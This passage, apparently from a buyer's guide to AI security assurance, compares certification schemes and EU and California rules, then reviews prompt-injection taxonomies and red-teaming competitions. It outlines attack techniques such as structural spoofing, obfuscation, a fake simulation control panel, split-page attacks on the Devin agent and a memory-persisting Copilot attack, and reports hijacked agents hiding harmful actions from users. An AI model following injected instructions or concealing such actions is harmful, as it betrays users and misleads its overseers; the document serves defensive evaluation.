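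The requirement's two example threats are poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and model inversion (reconstructing that data from the model's answers). HITRUST also refers to OWASP's advice on prompt injection, so a careful assessor may well ask for injection tests. But reports that covered only poisoning and inversion would seem to fit the wording. A buyer should therefore ask for the reports the assessor sampled, or at least a list of the types of attack they cover.

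Another HITRUST requirement applies only to non-generative models, such as a classifier that detects fraud, so it does not cover the language model in the email assistant. It aims to make models "more resistant to evasion and poisoning attacks", where evasion means crafting an input so that a model gives the wrong answer. The organisation must evaluate at least every six months whether these models need further protection, and must implement any measures it judges necessary.

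The vendor may also have relied on someone else's assessment. According to HITRUST's *Shared responsibility for… AI?*, an organisation can inherit 4 of the 44 requirements in full from an upstream provider and 21 in part. This makes sense for requirements such as the physical security of a data centre. A model developer's tests would be less reassuring if the maker of the email assistant relied on them, because the testers would not have attacked the assistant's own tools and permissions.

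HITRUST's sales material needs careful reading. *Robust AI System Security Assurance* contrasts the certificate's "prescriptive controls and independent testing" with the governance focus of ISO/IEC 42001. The contrast is fair for the controls, but the independent testing is the assessor's examination of those controls and need not include any attacks. HITRUST also reported in *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition*, after a review of 4,761 articles about threats, that its requirements cover over 97 per cent of adversarial techniques. This does not mean that 97 per cent of attacks on a certified product fail.

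The same post announced that vendors can now obtain the AI certificate on its own. HITRUST had earlier refused to allow this, and its *Is this a stand-alone certification?* gave the good reason that meaningful assurance about AI security must also consider the application, cloud services and data centre around the model. A buyer who is shown a standalone certificate should ask what evidence covers those layers. The buyer should also ask which version of the requirements the assessor used, since HITRUST (2026) merged more of them in a release of 8 May. An AI certificate that accompanies a general one lasts one or two years, depending on which general certificate the vendor holds.

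### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance runs the STAR Registry, a free public list of cloud and AI providers. Its AI programme, STAR for AI, uses the Alliance's catalogue of controls, the AI Controls Matrix. A registry entry may contain the provider's own answers, the result of an outside audit, or a mark that another body awarded, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

For a self-assessment, the provider fills in a questionnaire based on the matrix and publishes its answers. A buyer can read them without signing a confidentiality agreement, and a false answer could embarrass the provider or expose it to legal claims. But no outside auditor has to confirm the answers. If the maker of the email assistant states that it filters hostile inputs, the self-assessment gives the buyer no independent evidence that it does.

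A third-party audit gives stronger evidence. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), published in June, provides guidance for auditing companies that develop models. Under the control on input validation, auditors should verify that the developer regularly conducts red teaming against adversarial prompts, including multilingual prompts, prompts that use images or other media, and manipulated tokens. They should also check that the findings led to better controls. This is more specific about attacks than anything in SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. However, the auditors review red teaming that the developer arranges. The guidance is also about models, so an audit that follows it may not cover what an agent's tools can do.

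A buyer should check which audit the entry refers to, because the registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, whose auditors did not have to follow the Alliance's guidance on red teaming.

Since 30 June 2026, providers in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry that hold an AIUC-1 certificate have also been able to display AIUC's mark there. The Alliance does not retest the agent when it lists the mark, and it is one of AIUC-1's technical contributors, so the listing is not an independent second opinion. The Alliance's announcement refers to recognising "AIUC-1 certified organizations" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), but the certificate covers only the agent that the vendor submitted. The listing mainly helps a buyer confirm that a certificate exists.

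### Articles 15 and 42 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a law whose security requirements apply mainly to AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A recruiter's system for scoring CVs, which a candidate could mislead with a hidden line of text, is probably high-risk, while an ordinary email assistant probably isn't.

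Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", which describes the candidate's hidden line well, although the article does not name prompt injection. The article lists attacks that providers must address "where appropriate", including poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. It sets no maximum attack success rate.

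Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance and that suit the system's purpose. For most of the listed uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance, but outside organisations called notified bodies assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. The recruiter's vendor could therefore decide that a 2 per cent attack success rate was acceptable, run the tests itself and declare that the system complies, though a public authority could later disagree.

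Article 13 helps buyers somewhat by requiring the instructions for use to describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any known circumstances that could reduce it. A recruiter concerned about prompt injection should request this passage first. If it contains no figures for hidden text in CVs, the recruiter can reasonably ask how the provider concluded that the system was resilient.

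Under Article 42(2), authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity under a European cybersecurity scheme whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. The presumption applies only "in so far as" the certificate or statement covers those requirements. If the CV system's certificate covers encryption and user accounts but not hostile text, the presumption applies only to encryption and accounts, and the provider must show resistance to prompt injection in some other way.

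The shortcut covers cybersecurity, but not Article 15's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. It applies only to schemes under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, so a SOC 2 report or a certificate from AIUC, HITRUST or an ISO/IEC 42001 certification body does not qualify. The first of these European schemes, EUCC, adapts the older Common Criteria, which cover computer products in general, and has no requirements written for prompt injection. Where a scheme allows self-assessment, manufacturers can issue their own "statement of conformity."

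None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to a National Law Review report that month. They postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a vendor that claims to comply with Article 15 is describing its preparation for a future duty. The European Commission's original proposal did not change the wording of Articles 15 and 42(2), but a vendor that relies on either article should quote the consolidated text.

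The Commission gave the lack of technical standards as a main reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards and were still drafting the one on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, at the end of that year. A draft gives no presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 gives none either, because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

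### California's registry of AI auditors

California has started to regulate AI auditors. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. One covers how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other, AB 1405, covers a public registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called them a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

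The registry will not help anyone for some time, because the state has until 1 January 2029 to set it up, according to the text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The law defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of the email assistant for prompt injection would usually fall outside this definition, so a tester's absence from the registry may mean nothing.

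A buyer will be able to look up a registered auditor's registration number, contact details and accreditations, the California laws under which it audits, and a short description of its services. The most useful entry may be the auditor's standard operating procedure, which must list the standards it applies and describe the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. If an auditor claimed that its injection tests predicted real attacks, the buyer could see the evidence it gave, though the auditor may redact trade secrets.

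The law does not require the state to publish audit reports or the names of auditors' clients. The report goes to the audited company, and the buyer has to ask for it. It should be worth requesting because the auditor must describe the audit's limitations, including matters within the scope that it did not assess and material gaps in its access or evidence. If the auditor never saw the assistant's tool permissions, the buyer should be able to learn that from the report. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting rules by following the AICPA's professional standards, provided that their reports address the same subjects.

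The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, and from assigning anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit while employed by the audited company in the previous 12 months. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. But registration is not an endorsement, and the registry must display a statement saying so.

### The forms of assurance compared

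The table includes AIUC-1 for comparison. "Attack testing" here means deliberate attacks on the AI system, by anyone.

| Form of assurance | Object assessed | Attack testing required? | Public record | Period of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A named AI agent | Yes, at least every three months | Registry listing if the vendor adds one; full results go to the vendor | 12 months |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | A service company's controls | No | None for the full report; some vendors publish a SOC 3 version | No expiry date; covers a stated past period |
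| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | No | Certification body confirms status and scope on request | Usually three years, with yearly surveillance |
| HITRUST AI security | Security controls for a deployed AI system | Yes, at least yearly, but the vendor may do it and injection is not named | Vendor supplies the certification letter | One or two years when combined with a general certificate |
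| STAR for AI, self-assessment | A provider's own answers about its controls | No outside testing | Answers in the STAR Registry | Yearly update |
| STAR for AI, third-party audit | A provider's controls or management system | Depends on the audit; the Alliance's guidance looks for the provider's own red teaming | Entry in the STAR Registry | Follows the underlying audit or certificate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | A high-risk AI system | Testing required, but no specified injection attacks | EU database for most listed uses | No fixed end for self-assessment; up to four or five years for notified-body certificates |
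| California registry | None; it lists auditors | No | Auditor's details and methods, from 2029 | Annual registration fee |

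## PIAtlas and the nine-dimension taxonomy: naming the attack families in scope

Buyers need to know which attacks a product was tested against. A vendor could truthfully write "tested against prompt injection" after sending one kind of hidden sentence thousands of times, and testers have no agreed list of attack families for checking such a claim. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) surveyed more than twenty public collections of attacks and found no standard set of categories among them.

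The PIAtlas taxonomy sorts attacks by how the attacker constructs the injected text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each attack by its relation to the user's task and to the system that reads it. A good scope statement needs both kinds of information.

### PIAtlas: how the attacker constructs the text

Damianakis and Psounis started from a fixed request, such as getting an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address, and asked what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. In their simplified account, a model determines six things before it acts on an instruction: what the text means, who it appears to come from, how it ranks against other instructions, whether there is a good reason to obey it, what setting it belongs to, and what form the answer should take. Each depends on a different part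 of the text, and each part gives one class of attack.

| PIAtlas class | What the attacker does | Share of benchmark templates | Share of competition templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Gives an order, or cancels earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Formats the text to look like a trusted part of the system | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | Disguises the wording with a code, another language or a paraphrase | 5% | 69% |
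| Social engineering | Offers a reason to comply, such as urgency or authority | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | Places the request in a fiction, game or special mode | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | Dictates the form of the answer, or forbids a refusal | 8% | 12% |

The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because one attack can belong to several classes. The newsletter sent to the accountant's assistant, for example, could contain both an order and a claim that it comes from her manager. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

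The count of six classes is provisional. To test it, Damianakis and Psounis went through the 1,488 categories of 44 earlier schemes. They could place 779 in at least one class, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. This is reasonable support for the count, although Damianakis and Psounis both invented the classes and did the sorting.

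The percentages in the table come from Damianakis and Psounis's comparison of public test material. They merged twenty datasets with 868,374 records and found that almost half were exact copies. One family of datasets had 321,888 rows but only 4,190 distinct instructions, so a large set of test attacks may have very little variety. They then labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences.

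Several benchmarks that developers commonly use to evaluate agent defences cover only two to four of the six classes, and none of them covers scenario framing. One has 2,000 templates but covers only two classes, whereas a much older set of 20 templates covers all six. The competitors, who faced working defences, relied far more on disguised wording and false sources than the benchmarks do. A product could therefore do well on a popular benchmark without being tested against the attacks people use when a simple order fails.

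These figures show what people tried, not which class works best. Only 1.4 per cent of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions achieved their goal, and the comparison does not break down success by class. Competitors may have used obfuscation so often simply because they expected it to defeat filters. The comparison also uses data from only one competition, and the sample over-represents submissions that got the assistant to use its email tool.

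A language model assigned the labels, and one of the researchers independently labelled 300 templates as a check. The labels matched on about 98 per cent of the yes-or-no decisions about classes, but the full list of techniques matched for only 56 per cent of the templates. Correcting for the errors would lower the competition's share of obfuscation from 69 to 63 per cent, so the contrast remains. This suggests that two auditors checking a certificate could probably agree on the classes in a test but might well disagree on the finer techniques.

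Damianakis and Psounis deliberately left the channel, the attacker's goal and the number of turns out of PIAtlas. They examined 13 publicly disclosed attacks on real products and found that none combined more than three classes. Many depended on how the instruction was delivered, for example by hiding a plain instruction in a part of a web page that people don't see. A test that used all six classes in the bodies of emails could still miss a weakness in how the assistant reads attachments.

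### Nine dimensions: the task and the system

Chang and colleagues observed that the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate command. If a document contains an instruction to send a report to a certain address, an agent should send it when the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but not when the user has asked for a summary of the document. They therefore classified each injected instruction together with the user's task and the system around the model.

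The taxonomy includes a dimension only if no other dimension can fully express the same distinction and a change in it affects which defences work or what they need to observe. Nine dimensions met both criteria, and each has two possible values.

Five of the nine dimensions concern the instruction and its delivery: whether the system trusts the source, whether the attacker splits the attack across several inputs, whether the user can see the instruction in the normal view, whether a person could understand it without decoding or translating it, and whether it takes effect only under a stated condition. The other four concern the instruction's purpose: whether it is meant to change the agent's memory or settings for later tasks, whether it relates to the subject of the user's request, whether it changes which actions the agent takes or only their content, and whether the agent can still finish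 the user's task correctly.

A documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why several of these dimensions matter to a tester. An attacker planted an instruction in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot gave the user the requested summary and asked whether it was helpful. Either a positive or a negative reply triggered Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its memory, where it affected later conversations. A tester who stopped after the summary would have recorded the attack as a failure.

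In another case, the attacker split the instructions between two web pages. The first page got Devin, a coding agent, to start a local web server that exposed its files and to visit the second page. The second page got Devin to open that server to the internet. A filter that checks one page at a time may find nothing alarming enough to block.

Existing benchmarks contain few attacks of these kinds. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found that most attacks were visible, readable, unconditional, complete in one input and without lasting effects. The taxonomy's nine dimensions form 36 pairs with four combinations of values each, or 144 in total. The benchmarks together left out 19 of these combinations (13 per cent), including 15 of the 36 that join two less common values. Size was again a poor guide to variety, since LLMail-Inject has 208,095 distinct attacks but only four basic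 scenarios.

The team then ran a small experiment with 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. They had a language model rewrite each one to be conditional, related to the user's topic and aimed only at changing content, then tested both versions on GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model. None of the original attacks succeeded, but 7 of the 40 rewritten ones did (17.5 per cent).

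Without a defence, 7 of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. CaMeL, which separates the user's commands from outside data, let through 1, but the agent completed only 27.5 per cent of the users' tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, let through 3, and the agent completed 90 per cent of the tasks. MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour on the real task and on a masked version of it, let through 8.

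A difference between 0 and 7 successes is unlikely to be luck, but a difference between 1 and 3 easily could be. Each configuration had only one trial per attack. The rewriting also changed some of the users' tasks and the attackers' goals, so the experiment can't show which of the three properties caused the extra successes. Still, a narrow test can mislead. A certificate reporting no successes in 40 attempts would have been accurate, yet the same unprotected model would have failed almost a fifth of the rewritten tests.

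### Eight questions for a scope statement

Together, the two taxonomies cover most of what a buyer needs to know about the attacks in a test. A buyer needs answers to eight questions, and the table gives sample answers for an invented test of the accountant's assistant.

| Question | Help from the taxonomies | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Through which channels did the attacks enter? | The nine dimensions separate trusted from untrusted sources, but neither taxonomy classifies channels | Message bodies, attachments and calendar invitations from outside senders |
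| What did the attacker know, and what could they access? | Neither taxonomy classifies this | The type of product, but not its system prompt or its responses |
| Which techniques did the attacker use? | The six PIAtlas classes | All six, and two combinations |
| How many turns did an attack take? | The nine dimensions record attacks split across inputs, which is related but not identical | One message |
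| Could an attack persist in memory? | A separate dimension covers lasting changes to the agent | Not applicable, because this version has no memory |
| Which languages and media did the attacks use? | PIAtlas treats a change of language as obfuscation; neither taxonomy classifies images or audio | English, Spanish and German text |
| What action did the attacker want? | The nine dimensions separate a new action from altered content | Sending invoices, deleting messages or falsifying a summary |
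| Would the user notice? | Two dimensions cover visibility and completion of the user's task | Half of the instructions were invisible in the normal view |

The attacker's knowledge deserves more attention than it gets in the taxonomies. In preliminary work, Damianakis and Psounis gave an automated attacker the user's task and the injection's goal, and let it revise AgentDojo's attacks repeatedly. They reported that it eventually succeeded on a high share of tasks against recent models, but did not publish the figures. A test in which the attacker sends each message blind may therefore be a poor guide to how a product would fare against an attacker who can buy it and practise on it.

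A certificate also needs to distinguish "not applicable" from "not tested". Chang and colleagues ruled out a category only when they knew the system lacked the relevant feature, and marked it as unknown when they had too little information. If an assistant has no memory, testers can properly skip attacks on memory. But if the vendor adds memory six months later, those attacks change from "not applicable" to "not tested", and the buyer should be able to see this from the certificate.

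Some categories depend on conventions that the scheme owner should publish. Chang and colleagues treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, although another team could reasonably call both "travel". Two auditors with different conventions could describe the same set of attacks differently.

### Why no test covers every combination

Even a coarse list of attack types produces too many combinations to test thoroughly. A scheme with six channels, eight techniques, five goals and three languages would have 6 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 720 combinations, such as stealing data through a disguised instruction in a Spanish attachment. If 300 attempts at one combination all fail, its true success rate is probably below 1 per cent. Making 300 attempts at every combination would take 216,000 attempts.

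A more realistic test has far fewer attacks per cell. Mindgard reports 5,000 scenarios for AIUC-1, which would put about seven in each cell if AIUC spread them evenly. Even if all seven attacks in a cell failed, the true success rate could still be about 35 per cent. Also recording whether the attack takes several turns and whether it persists in memory would raise the number of cells from 720 to 2,880. Within a single cell, the attacker can also reword an instruction endlessly. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible 50-token texts at around 10 to the power of 250.

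A scheme can make the problem manageable by starting from what the product reads and what it can do. Suppose the accountant's assistant reads message bodies, attachments and calendar invitations, but cannot open web pages or shared files and receives no results from outside tools. It can send messages, delete them and write summaries, but it has no memory and cannot make payments. That leaves three channels and three goals, so there are 3 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 216 cells. All three languages stay in scope even if every customer writes in English, because the attacker chooses the language and the model can probably read it.

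The auditor should confirm these reductions from the product's settings. If the vendor wrongly states that the assistant ignores attachments, the test will omit a third of the 216 cells.

Testers can reduce the work further by requiring only that each pair of values occur together at least once, the criterion Chang and colleagues used to measure benchmark coverage. Of the 216 cells, 24 carefully chosen ones would be enough. But a weakness may appear only when three properties coincide, and the rewritten attacks in their experiment combined exactly three. It is probably better to test every cell for the most damaging goal, here invoice theft, and to sample the other goals more lightly.

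Each cell also needs variety. Damianakis and Psounis recommended several distinct templates for every class, extra attention to classes with little benchmark coverage, and a separate set of attacks by people who can adapt to the defences.

### OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS

Certification schemes often refer to better-known threat lists instead. HITRUST, for instance, points to OWASP's advice on prompt injection. These lists are good sources of test ideas, but their categories are much broader than the cells above.

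OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August, which describes the most critical risks, with attack scenarios and suggested mitigations. Prompt injection is one of the ten entries. The others include sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency and improper output handling, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking helps companies set priorities but does not measure how often attacks succeed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that practitioners again ranked prompt injection first despite relatively few recorded incidents.

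MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS divides prompt injection into *Direct*, *Indirect* and *Triggered*. The first two terms have their usual meanings, and *Indirect* includes multimedia as well as text. *Triggered* covers prompts activated by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment.

All three of the email assistant's channels, and all of the techniques and languages, fall under the "indirect" entry. A vendor could send the assistant one newsletter with a hidden English sentence and accurately map that test to the OWASP entry on prompt injection and the ATLAS entry on indirect injection. The resulting table would look the same as one based on thousands of varied attacks.

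Some mappings involve no attacks. OWASP's *Resources Library* offers a "crosswalk" that connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in other security and compliance frameworks. The crosswalk can help a company find the right control for a known risk, but because it only links documents, it can be complete and correct without anyone having tested a product.

The lists also have gaps. Damianakis and Psounis found that about three-quarters of the competition templates used structural spoofing. They also found that ATLAS includes it as a named category, but OWASP's entry on prompt injection and NIST's classification do not. A tester who worked only from OWASP's categories could easily leave it out.

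The broader entries are still useful for choosing goals and conditions. For "excessive agency", testers should try every action the assistant can take, and for "triggered" injection, they should include instructions that wait for a later event. When a vendor presents a mapping, the buyer can ask for the number of attempts and successes behind each row.

### A model paragraph on attack coverage

In their checklist, Chang and colleagues advise developers of defences to report coverage by category and name any categories they left out. The following example does this for a certificate, using an invented test and invented figures. A separate part of the scope statement would describe the product.

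> The testers made 8,160 attempts at indirect prompt injection through message bodies, text attachments and calendar invitations from senders outside the customer's organisation. They knew what type of product they were attacking, but did not know its system prompt or filter settings and could not see its responses. They used each of the six PIAtlas classes, and combined social engineering with structural spoofing and with scenario framing. Each attack consisted of one message. For invoice theft, the testers made 100 attempts in each of 72 combinations of channel, technique and language (English, Spanish and German). For message deletion and summary falsification, they made 20 attempts in each of 48 combinations, all in English. Half of the attacks hid the instruction from the user's normal view. The theft and deletion attacks also told the assistant to complete the user's request as usual.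 Attacks on memory did not apply, because the tested version keeps no information between sessions. The testers did not try deletion or falsification in Spanish or German, which leaves 96 relevant combinations untested. They also left out other languages, images and audio, messages from colleagues' accounts, attacks split across several messages, instructions that wait for a later event, and attackers who revise their messages after seeing the assistant's responses. This certificate makes no claim about resistance to these untested attacks. The annex gives the number of attempts and successes for each combination tested.

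## The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena: how results depend on channel and number of attempts

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is a public competition in which people try to hijack AI agents by planting text in the material the agents read. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran it over three weeks and published the results in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model.

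The UK AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories sponsored the competition. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis methods, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and attacks on its models had some of the lowest success rates. Participants saw only random pseudonyms for the models, so they could not deliberately spare or target one company.

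### What counted as a success

The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or a shop's order system, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and one place where the attacker could insert text. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes part of a marketing email and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

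In 32 scenarios, an attack had to meet two conditions to succeed. The agent had to carry out the harmful action, which a program checked by comparing its tool calls with the target. The agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of the attack, which a language model judged on a scale from 0 to 10. Seven other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

The concealment condition makes the published rates much lower than the rates for the harmful action alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its answer passed the concealment check in only about 53 per cent of those cases, giving its published rate of 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that check in 23.7 per cent of the cases where it took the harmful action, so its published rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it took the action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts.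 That estimate may be too low, because the judges scored only the attacks that participants submitted, and participants had little reason to submit an attack that the agent's answer had revealed.

The rate a buyer needs depends on whether the damage can be undone. If the accountant's assistant sends her invoices to a stranger and then mentions it in the morning summary, the attack counts as a failure under the Arena's rules, even though the stranger has the invoices.

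### Success rates by model and by setting

The published rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four pilot scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5 per cent, and Kimi K2's was 4.8 per cent. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Across all the models, however, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness and scores on a test of scientific knowledge, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored almost the same on that test despite their different rates. A buyer therefore can't infer resistance from a model's general ability.

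Attacks succeeded in 4.82 per cent of attempts on tool use, 3.13 per cent on computer use and 2.51 per cent on coding. The order was different for some models. Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable in computer use (1.1 per cent) than in tool use (0.6 per cent), and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in computer use was 16.2 per cent, almost twice its overall rate of 8.5 per cent. A company that wanted Gemini to operate a web browser would have greatly underestimated the risk if it had relied on the overall rate.

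The averages for the settings do not isolate the effect of the channel. The computer-use average excludes three models that cannot read images. The coding scenarios also used transcripts from real coding tools, while many of the tool-use scenarios used simulated responses. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the real transcripts more closely resembled the models' safety training data, which could explain part of the lower rate for coding.

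Later results for a single model show a much wider gap between settings. VentureBeat, citing the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. In a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. An issuer could truthfully put either figure on a certificate that named only the model and not the setting.

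### Which attacks transferred between models

After the competition, Gray Swan selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine per pair of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 per cent on Opus 4.5.

Attacks transferred mainly from more robust models to less robust ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who finds a way past the most robust model will therefore probably get past many others, but practising on a weak model does little to prepare an attacker for a strong one. If a certifying body tests a strong model with a library of attacks collected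 from weak models, the strong model may look almost invulnerable.

The 2.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 also depends on which models the attacks came from. The set included 344 attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5, because so few attacks on Opus had succeeded. At least half of those 44 worked on Opus again, so they account for at least 22 of its roughly 67 failures. A set with more attacks from resistant models would have given Opus a worse result.

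One attack template told the model that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel for the simulation's rules. Gray Swan found 63 nearly identical versions, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A tester who left out this template might miss a weakness that affects half of an agent's tasks.

### Limits of the design

Each scenario gave participants one fixed place for their text, such as a comment field in a product review, and the agent read it at the end of a conversation that the organisers had written. A real attacker who wanted the accountant's invoices could try the body of an email, an attachment and a calendar invitation, then keep using whichever worked best. The agent also had only one turn after reading the text, so the Arena did not test attacks that build up over several exchanges.

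In other respects the participants had an easier task than real attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew the exact tool call they had to produce. A stranger who emails the accountant would have to guess what she has asked her assistant to do and which tools it has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. But the results don't establish an upper bound on the risk of a product, because the fixed position and the concealment condition both made success harder.

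The competition also tested models without the safeguards of deployed products. Some vendors filter requests to their models by default, and the organisers asked them to switch those filters off. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, to be fair to models that lack it. The transferred attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 in 30 per cent of cases with reasoning and 35 per cent without, so this setting can matter. A vendor that advertises the 0.5 per cent result of the model inside its product is therefore citing a test of the model without the product's safeguards.

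### The 2025 competition and later models

An earlier Gray Swan competition, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, compared direct and indirect attacks and did not generally require concealment. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct attacks 5.7 per cent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as unauthorised purchases, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8 per cent of the time and direct attacks 4.2 per cent.

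A result that combines the two channels therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks. At the 2025 rates, 900 direct attacks and 100 indirect ones would give a combined rate of about 7.8 per cent, while 500 of each would give 16.4 per cent. The indirect rate is the relevant one for the accountant's assistant.

The rates are lower now, but the gap between direct and indirect attacks remains. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own results from August 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. The two tests used different attacks, so the exact ratio between these rates means little.

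Zou and colleagues also turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and with 10 to 100 queries most models did so in nearly all of them. Newer models did better. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent within 10 attempts and 63 per cent within 100.

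TechFeed reported that by the summer of 2026 Claude models had scored almost perfectly on the 2025 benchmark, and Anthropic had replaced it with a new one containing 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. On the newer benchmark, the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the system card passage in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

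Gray Swan now publishes such results in its own tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates within 15 attempts, ranging from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. So the best models have improved a great deal since 2025, but a buyer can't assume that a new model is resistant.

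These benchmarks replay attacks from past competitions, but attackers can invent new ones. Gray Swan relaunched its competitions in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). That is more than seven times the Arena's original prize money, so the attack success rate against a model could rise in the new competitions simply because more skilled people attack it.

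### Success within k attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 10 per cent within 10 attempts and 63 per cent within 100. At 0.5 per cent, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the Arena, it is 39 per cent within 100 attempts and over 99 per cent within 1,000. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) similarly notes that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Most of those inputs are harmless, and k, the number of attempts, should count only the hostile ones.

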